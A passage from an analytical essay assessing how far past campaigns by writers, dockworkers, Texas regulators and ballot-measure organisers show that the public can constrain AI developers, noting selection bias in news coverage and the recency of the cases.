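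The threatened actors in these cases hardly tried to change who controls advanced AI, so the results don't show that they can't. The writers wanted secure work, and Texans wanted water. A campaign to put an AI company's best models under shared control would face richer and more determined opposition, but nobody has yet tested whether it could succeed.

News coverage also makes success look more common than it is. Suppose 100 groups campaign against some use of AI and ten succeed. If journalists report all ten successes but only five of the 90 failures, readers will think two-thirds of campaigns succeed, when only a tenth did. The count of 41 ballot measures avoids this problem because it includes the one that failed. But campaigners probably chose to hold votes where they expected to win.

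These cases are also recent, and none involved a rising actor that had already taken power. Studios needed writers, and ports needed dockworkers. Developers needed the Texas grid, which is probably why so many of them answered the state's questions, although a developer with its own power station did not have to.
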